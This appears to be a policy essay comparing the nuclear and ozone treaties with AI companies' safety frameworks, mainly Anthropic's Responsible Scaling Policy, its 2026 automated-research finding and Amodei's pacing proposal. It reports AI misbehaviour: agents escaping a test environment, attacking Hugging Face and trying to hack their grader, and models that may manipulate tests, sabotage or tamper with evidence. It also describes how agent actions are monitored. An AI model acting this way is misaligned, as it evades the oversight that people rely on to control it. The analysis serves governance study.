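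None of the countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons has any, so no warheads have been dismantled under it. The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they never intended to join, because the ban ignored the security reasons for which countries rely on these weapons. The objection is serious because a country that disarms before its rival is in a worse position than a company that tests before its rival. But it doesn't explain why the nuclear powers have not taken steps that would leave their relative strength unchanged, such as ratifying the treaty banning nuclear tests together. The ban's supporters also hope to change opinion rather than arsenals, as earlier bans on landmines and chemical weapons did, and it could take decades to assess whether they have succeeded.

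The NPT review conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row without an agreed outcome. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* attributes the failures to three disagreements. The United States blocked the 2015 document over a proposed conference, Russia blocked the 2022 document over its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and in 2026 the United States and Iran disagreed over references to Iran's nuclear programme. None of these disputes was about how fast to disarm, but under the consensus rule any member can block an agreed outcome for any reason.

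The 2026 draft was modest in any case. According to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), it would have reaffirmed commitments from 1995, 2000 and 2010. IPS, a news agency, found that successive versions had weakened the nuclear powers' obligations. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames those powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously.

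The treaty has done far better at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons than at disarmament. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the NPT with a central role in preventing that spread. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen or more might have them within about a decade. The members without nuclear weapons accepted a precise rule and regular inspections, while the members with them promised to negotiate disarmament.

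### Why the ozone treaty tightened

The economist Scott Barrett (not the philosopher Barrett who argued against targets earlier) gives the best-known explanation in his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*. He argues that because no world government can force countries to keep a treaty, the treaty has to make joining and complying in their interest. In his view, the Montreal Protocol did this with its trade ban.

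In this invented example, there are ten identical countries. Cutting pollution costs a country 6 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. Trade between any two countries is worth 2 to each, and both lose that amount if a treaty member bans trade with an outsider. The table shows the payoffs for a country deciding whether to join the treaty.

| Others already in | No ban: join | No ban: stay out | Ban: join | Ban: stay out |
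|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | −23 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | −8 | −5 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | −5 | −6 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | −9 |

Without a ban on trade with non-members, a country always does better by 5 if it stays out of the treaty, so nobody joins and every country ends up with 0 instead of the 4 it would get if all joined. With a ban, joining becomes the better choice once six others have joined, and the rest then follow. The entry threshold matters because the early joiners would otherwise suffer badly. No member had to stop trading with outsiders until countries with two-thirds of consumption had committed.

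The threat also has to be credible, because a trade ban hurts the countries that impose it. Scott Barrett argues that it was credible in this case because, without a ban, factories would have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone the members' cuts. Chemical companies inside the treaty also wanted protection from those factories.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts more weight on self-interest. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had made the cuts alone, the benefit would have been about $1.4 trillion. The richest and largest user of CFCs therefore hardly faced a collective-action problem. Sunstein contrasts this with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty before Paris, citing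 estimates that the United States would have paid far more than it gained.

A third explanation is the structure of the industry. A handful of companies made most CFCs, they could see a profitable replacement, and one firm's change of position could change a government's. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply most of the world's energy, and the companies and countries that sell them have no comparable product to switch to.

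These accounts are more compatible than their authors sometimes suggest. Self-interest explains why the United States led, but more than half of its estimated benefit depended on what other countries did, and for them the trade ban, the fund and the cheaper substitutes all mattered. The effects of these three are hard to separate. Members hardly ever had to enforce the ban because nearly every country joined, but that would be true whether the threat worked or was unnecessary. The Kigali Amendment looks like a better test, since its ban on trading HFCs with countries that haven't joined doesn't begin until 2033. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica. The distant threat may have helped, but so many early ratifications suggest that money and willing manufacturers explain much of the participation.

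Scott Barrett's argument is strongest as a criticism of the Paris Agreement. He and the economist Astrid Dannenberg ran an experiment in which groups set a shared target, made pledges and then contributed money to avoid a collective loss. People promised more when other members reviewed their pledges, but they hardly contributed more. The Paris Agreement uses this kind of review, and governments have so far behaved similarly. But students in a laboratory don't face voters or courts, so the experiment can't show that review never works.

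Binding limits without enforcement have not done better. The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was going to miss its target. Trade measures are also harder to apply to carbon than to CFCs. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains a banned gas, but has to know how a foreign mill was powered to work out the emissions from making a tonne of steel. The European Union now charges importers for such emissions, and developing countries attacked the charge at Antalya as a unilateral trade measure. The Montreal ban was part of the treaty itself and came with a fund, which probably made it easier for poorer countries to accept.

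For nuclear weapons, enforcement explains little of the difference, because the countries that would have to enforce disarmament are the ones that have not disarmed. The five recognised nuclear powers each have a veto in the UN Security Council. The NPT's other members used to have one source of leverage, since the treaty was due to expire after 25 years unless they renewed it. They gave that up in 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely in return for promises about disarmament.

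### Two ways the pairing fails

A goal excuses inaction when people treat adopting it as a substitute for working towards it. The risk is greatest when the goal has a distant date or depends on a remedy that doesn't exist yet, so that nobody now in office has to act on it. The new 1.5°C path requires removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, about eight years of current emissions, and UNEP doubts that removal on that scale is possible. A government can approve the goal and leave the removal to its successors. At Antalya, opponents of references to carbon capture feared that governments would use the technology to justify producing more fossil fuels. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) makes a related complaint, that UNEP described the overshoot at length but said little about phasing out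 fossil fuels.

Dropping the goal would not obviously help, because governments would then be accountable for even less. National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* reports that UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, admitted the failure in October 2026, saying "We procrastinated". She could say so only because there was a date by which governments should have acted.

A temporary step can become permanent, usually because the people who benefit from it can block its replacement or because it removes the pressure that produced it. The NPT's division of the world into five countries with nuclear weapons and everyone else was meant to last only until disarmament, but those five control the timetable. The 1963 test ban left underground tests legal, but it cut the fallout that had alarmed the public and so weakened the pressure for a full ban.

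The Montreal Protocol's limits don't cover ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, because in the early years governments assumed that only about 0.5 per cent of this material escaped. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, conclude that industrial emissions are now slowing that recovery. The exemption was reasonable when total production was enormous, but governments have kept it as other emissions have fallen.

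The 1987 cuts could have become permanent in the same way, since many governments thought 50 per cent was a sensible place to stop. New science and willing producers prevented this. The treaty's drafting also helped, because the 50 per cent cut was to take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted against it.

The regulator can use the same default for its two developers by writing the thirty-day notice rule so that, after three years, every release needs an inspector's approval unless the legislature votes to keep the notice rule. If the notice rule instead had an expiry date, which would suit the philosopher Barrett's preference for rules that are easy to undo, the careless developer could escape it by blocking the vote to renew it. With a default that tightens, the careless developer has to win a vote to avoid the stricter rule.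 However, if requiring approval turns out to be a mistake, the careful developer will also need to win that vote.

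## How AI companies separate what they will do alone from what they recommend for all

AI companies have no treaty that binds their rivals, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary set of rules about catastrophic risks, now lists the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. The first column contains interim targets, the steps Anthropic expects to take "regardless of what any other company does". The second comes close to an end-state standard, listing what Anthropic thinks all frontier developers, the companies building AI at or near the most capable level, would have to do to keep those risks low.

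### From one promise to two columns

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind. In September 2023, it promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeats the promise in its opening lines. The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels required for more dangerous models.

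| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | The promise to hold back without adequate safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two research thresholds instead of one; no more promise to design the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
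| 3.0 | February 2026 | Company plan separated from industry recommendations |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; a reminder that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | An outside trust can ask for external reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower research threshold; unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

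Anthropic loosened requirements several times before 2026 and gave a reason each time. It admitted after the first year that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It said testing every three months had forced its staff to hurry. It excluded insiders because it thought the dangers ASL-3 covers come mostly from users who get around the safeguards, and much less from theft. These reasons are plausible, but a company that writes its own rules also decides which ones have proved impractical.

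Version 3.0 changed what the promise depended on, and Anthropic gave the collective-action problem as its reason. It argued that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one of them paused while the rest went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research. In the regulator's invented estimates, a lone pause like this raised the total risk. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not arisen yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

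Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and still seems to be the latest version. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the newest item on the company's policy page in mid-November was a risk report from August.

### Four thresholds

Each row of Anthropic's table starts with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company thinks developers should take stronger precautions.

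| Capability threshold | What Anthropic will do | What it recommends for all |
|---|---|---|
| **Known weapons.** AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present protections or improve them: filters on dangerous requests, checks on trusted users, rewards for finding flaws, security controls | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the products or by stealing the model |
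| **New weapons.** AI can stand in for the few hundred experts able to develop novel weapons as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Extend the same protections to more uses; advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to such weapons | The same argument, but for well-funded and well-staffed attackers |
| **Misaligned AI in sensitive work.** AI has enough access and skill at deception to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that AI systems won't commit such sabotage |
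| **Automated research.** AI replaces top research teams or dramatically speeds up their work | Projects on security, monitoring and testing, with published reports | A strong argument that users, thieves, insiders and the AI itself won't cause a catastrophe |

The company column mostly lists activities, while the industry column lists conclusions that a developer must be able to defend. Anthropic used to specify controls for future models in advance, but says it found this too rigid. A developer can adapt an argument to new evidence, but somebody has to judge whether the argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that developers will disagree about this, and would prefer third parties to decide which companies must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. The industry column therefore assumes an enforcer as well as willing companies, much as Rawls included penalties in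 his ideal.

The gap between the columns varies by row. For known weapons and misaligned AI, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard continuously but does not guarantee this, because attackers adapt and AI systems may learn to detect and manipulate tests. It makes no such forecast for new weapons or automated research. The industry standard for those two would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which defences can stop most operations by the best state hackers.

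Anthropic's recommended industry standard also allows for outsiders who ignore it. It requires a developer to protect its models only against the strongest attackers that no credible safety regime controls, so the recommended security would fall if more companies and governments joined such a regime. Noncompliance by others therefore widens the gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it commits to do alone, because it raises what a developer would have to do to be safe and is also Anthropic's reason for promising less.

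### The two columns on automated research

Anthropic worries most about AI that automates AI research, because faster progress there could bring on all the other dangers in quick succession. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

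Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power in a year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled in speed if a single year brings a gain of 81. Anthropic compares the speed of progress both with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI and with what it would otherwise expect.

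Version 3.4 narrowed this test. Suppose shortages of chips and new ideas would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools exactly made up the loss. Research would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the overall rate would be unchanged, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. Anthropic reasons that progress in such a case might simply continue at a steady rate, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway progress.

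The table compares what the two columns require once the threshold is met.

| Danger | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for all |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by governments | Fund and complete ambitious, unconventional research projects on security | Security good enough that stolen models don't help even the strongest states cause a catastrophe |
| Insiders | Record all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour | Controls that even the chief executive couldn't get round |
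| The AI itself | Test Claude's tendencies systematically, partly by examining its internal workings | Evidence that models have no dangerous goals or are unlikely to act on them, allowing for the chance that an AI has tampered with the evidence |
| Misuse by customers | Employ testers who find more ways past the safeguards than the outsiders in its reward programme do | Safeguards that state-backed teams can't reliably defeat |

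Anthropic also promises to publish its progress on all of these and to have at least one outside expert review it.

Anthropic could finish every item in its own plan and still fall far short of the recommendation. The security research might show that no affordable defence stops a determined government, and the records might reveal an insider's misuse only after the harm was done. But the plan is more feasible, because Anthropic can schedule a research project but not a breakthrough. An outsider with access could check whether the records exist, which is easier than judging whether a company's models are free of dangerous goals.

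### Goals, reports and approvals

Anthropic puts its company plan into practice through a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as hard commitments. It grades its progress in public and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it has failed to reach it. On 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after version 3.0 appeared, it marked two goals as achieved. It had launched its ambitious security projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is an easy goal, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed ones.

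The roadmap resembles the pledges under the Paris Agreement. It is weaker in that its goals don't have to become more ambitious each time, but stronger in that a company has far more control over its own laboratories than a government has over a country's emissions.

Every three to six months Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report. If Anthropic believes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk but goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.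 If its low marginal risk is a major reason for going ahead, the report needs approval from the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

A second opinion makes sense here, because the company profits from going ahead. But Anthropic's own staff judge whether the argument has played a major role, and an executive who wanted to avoid the Trust could describe the absolute risk as low.

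External reviewers can challenge that kind of judgement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before it could do all of it.

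### Promises that depend on rivals

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic makes commitments that depend on its competitors and cover three situations. The first two involve models it calls highly capable, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
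| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

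The first promise is close to the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader slows down without falling behind. It also fits the regulator's estimates, in which pausing alone lowered the risk as long as the rival was years behind. The second promise addresses Rawls's assurance problem, since Anthropic commits to doing its part once it knows the others are doing theirs.

Anthropic makes no specific promise for the case in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, although it rewrote the policy because it feared that case. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

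Anthropic's promises also do not apply when it is unsure how far ahead it is. If it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it is a year ahead of everyone else, that is probably not clear evidence, so it would have no duty to delay, even though a delay would probably be safe. The more secretive its rivals are, the less often the promises apply. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

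The second promise would not be enough to start cooperation if every company adopted it. If three companies each agree to meet the standard once the other two have met it, all three could stay below it forever without breaking their word. At least one has to meet the standard first, or all three have to agree to meet it together.

Only the third promise could apply to a model that helps people develop new biological weapons but cannot yet speed up AI research enough to count as highly capable. Anthropic has not promised to delay because of that danger, even if it is far ahead of its competitors.

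### The dispute over the dropped promise

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from what he called "binding ourselves to the mast". But he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

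Karnofsky is right about the text, and anyone who read it closely knew that the promise had an escape clause. But a promise with an escape clause can still shape what people do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when they made important decisions. He considers the new document a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time and its main requirement, a strong argument, is flexible. Readers therefore have to trust the company.

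GovAI's researchers narrowly sided with Anthropic. They think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. They also welcome the roadmap and Risk Reports for making the company more transparent, although both still rely largely on self-reporting. They worry most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The policy is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but this risk is real because rivals can now cite the most safety-minded company's view that unilateral promises are unwise.

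Mowshowitz also objects that if the industry column describes what it would take to keep the world safe, then a company that does less is, by its own account, doing too little. He cites the analyst Peter Wildeford, who thinks that if Anthropic doesn't match its own recommendations, at least while it is in front, that would be a sign that voluntary self-governance has largely failed. Anthropic has a partial answer, because it has promised to follow the recommendations when it is in front, provided it has crossed the research threshold and the evidence of its lead is clear. It can also say that if it alone met the industry standard, the world would still not be safe, because others would fall short.

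That second answer works better for some precautions than for others. The value of security depends much less on what rivals do than the value of a pause does. If Anthropic protects its models from theft, thieves can't misuse them, and the company can keep competing, though more slowly and at greater expense. The protection loses much of its value only if thieves can get an equally capable model from someone else. When Anthropic has the best model, the collective-action argument gives it little reason to settle for weaker security.

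Critics have also asked which of Anthropic's documents could be enforced in court. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, including that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and that it wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that puts no binding limits on how it uses its models internally. Anthropic wrote that framework for California's SB 53, which lets the state fine large developers that break their own published frameworks. Such a law gives any company a reason to keep its ambitions out of the document that the state can enforce. Dario Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of costly decisions, including Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its delay in releasing its Mythos model.

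Mowshowitz's broadest criticism is of the strategy behind the policy. Under this strategy, which Anthropic calls a race to the top, the company builds frontier AI while showing that responsible practices are possible, and expects rivals to copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that this also induces rivals to race to superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's own practices are woefully inadequate. Amodei's evidence comes from recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. If examples are that influential, dropping a promise may influence rivals too, as GovAI fears.

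The strategy makes sense if racing carefully lowers the total risk, but Anthropic is the main judge of whether it does. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### How other frameworks treat a careless rival

Anthropic warned in the October 2024 version of its policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar rule to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. If another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards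 more protective than the rival's.

Google DeepMind argued in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some precautions lose much of their value to society unless every relevant company takes them. It therefore recommended them to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same.

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory sets criteria in advance for which risks from its model it would accept, and goes ahead only if the model's risks meet them. The criteria apply to the signatory's own model, so a rival's carelessness doesn't justify going ahead with a model that fails them.

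| Document | Effect of a rival's weaker safeguards | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | No duty to meet the industry standard | Board and Trust approval if marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI, 2025 | May lower its requirements | Must stay more protective than the rival and admit the change |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | May not adopt some precautions | None specified |
| EU code, 2025 | None | The company writes its own criteria |

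OpenAI's rule lets a company weaken its safeguards when a rival's are weaker, as long as its own stay stronger than the rival's. Suppose two companies follow this rule and keep their safeguards at 8 on a scale of 10, and a third releases a similar system at 3. Each of the first two may now drop to 4, provided it thinks its own change adds little risk. If the third company then falls to 1, both may drop to 2. Anthropic's plan for itself doesn't depend on rivals, so it doesn't allow this kind of decline, but it requires less than OpenAI's standard does before any relaxation.

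The EU can do without a competitor clause more easily than a company can, because EU rules cover every developer that sells there. But competition can still influence how a company writes its criteria. A company that fears falling behind can set loose limits at the start and never need an exception.

### The finding of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had met the automated-research threshold. This was the first serious test of the two columns.

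In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to an unredacted copy, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

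METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. On 5 November, it published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Its best guess was that AI help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

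The philosopher Toby Ord objected that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. He thought that, allowing for this, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main evidence, only the part it could publish. That is true, but it means outsiders cannot settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster.

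METR's range includes a doubling, so the measurements alone did not show whether Anthropic had met its threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had. Anthropic reached the same conclusion on different grounds, because the threshold is also met if the company expects a doubling. Its filing based the finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had probably not crossed the threshold.

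Counting expected acceleration is sensible because by the time a new model's scores show that research has accelerated, the faster research has been under way for months. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it, and Zinner notes that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

Under the company column, Anthropic now had to carry out its plan, for which the policy sets no deadlines. The security projects had begun in the spring, well before the finding. Part of the monitoring was also in place, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged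 about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated checks, and passed about 50 of the most serious to people. This is progress towards recording everything, but it covers only one platform, and people see few of the flagged records.

The industry column called for a strong argument that neither thieves, insiders, customers nor the AI itself would cause a catastrophe. Anthropic offered none in the filing. It wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that more reports would follow. A few days earlier Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, had promised new safety and security measures and an analysis of how well the company was meeting its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had also postponed a training run to improve its security, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song,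 New Ticker* points out that it had disclosed this to investors on 26 October, two weeks before the finding.

It is unclear which of the promises about rivals applied, because they depend on whether Anthropic has a highly capable model or will have one imminently. The company's expectations suggest that it will, but it has named no such model. The promise to delay would then depend on whether Anthropic had clear evidence that it led its competitors, which it did not address when it announced the finding. It is also unclear whether the requirement for an outside review applied, because it covers reports on highly capable models, and Anthropic had just judged that its newest released model probably didn't qualify.

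Anthropic's 2025 policy would have been much harder to satisfy than the 2026 version. It had a similar threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI development, and crossing it called for at least enough security to resist theft by governments. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to stop training such models or publicly relax its promise, neither of which it had to do under the 2026 version.

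The weaker consequences may have made the finding easier to announce. A company that had to stop work on crossing a threshold would have a strong motive to doubt the evidence, especially nine days before its shares began trading. But Anthropic also had a legal reason to be candid, because it disclosed the finding in a document for investors, where a false statement can bring penalties. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

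## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI development in steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. He wanted companies to continue training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up and for outsiders to confirm that it had. Two months later, Anthropic reported that it had met its automated-research threshold.

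Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents during a test. About 1,200 of them escaped from their closed environment, according to the law firm Holland & Knight, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could hijack computers across the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

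### Three steps and four levels

Under Amodei's plan, companies would begin by admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts with offices, badges and company laptops who check whether a developer follows its own safety rules. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. For example, a model that could hack at a given level might need certain safety certificates before its developer could go further. Finally, the democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

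Amodei describes four possible global agreements, from most to least feasible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The table's last column adds what each government would need to find out about the other.

| Level | What governments would agree | What each would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban | Not to use AI for obviously dangerous purposes, such as making biological weapons | Whether the other side's models refuse such requests |
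| Testing | To test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body | Whether testers saw each model in time |
| Speed limit | To limit how fast AI improves itself | How much of the other side's research AI is doing |
| Full pacing, "or even 'pause'" | To limit the overall rate of AI development substantially | Every large computing project in the other country |

The narrow ban has a precedent. In November 2024 Washington and Beijing agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, as The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) points out. But neither government had wanted to delegate those decisions, so the agreement gives little indication of whether they would accept a limit on the pace of AI development.

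A company can admit evaluators on its own because the burden is about the same whatever its rivals do, whereas slowing down hurts it more when rivals keep going. Evaluators also make the later steps more achievable, because a promise to slow down as long as others do is of little use unless somebody can detect a breach.

### Who agreed, and to what

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days. Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities alone would not be pacing, because a company's unreleased models could go on improving one another. Aditya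 Sinha's column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that none of the three named a rate, so their endorsements did not commit them to any particular pace.

President Trump refused, arguing that the United States must not lose its lead over China, as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The two governments did make a small start that month, when the White House hosted a Chinese state visit and took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

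On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of commitments. Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed for the industry. Each company promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking
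- an internal team to make sure the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that problems get fixed

Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the signatories set no penalties and did not settle who would choose the auditors or what standards the auditors would apply.

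The accord is an easy interim target, since large developers already monitor and test their models, and all six companies could keep it without slowing down. It is still of some use, because a board committee that has received a bad report can't later claim ignorance, and because the signatories conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that if even one company backed out of its voluntary commitments, that would be enough to endanger the public, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

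### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access in October. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

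Mowshowitz thinks that neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. Sinha objects to Amodei's comparison with banking because bank examiners work for the supervisor, not for the bank. He also cites the investor David Sacks, who has pointed out that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

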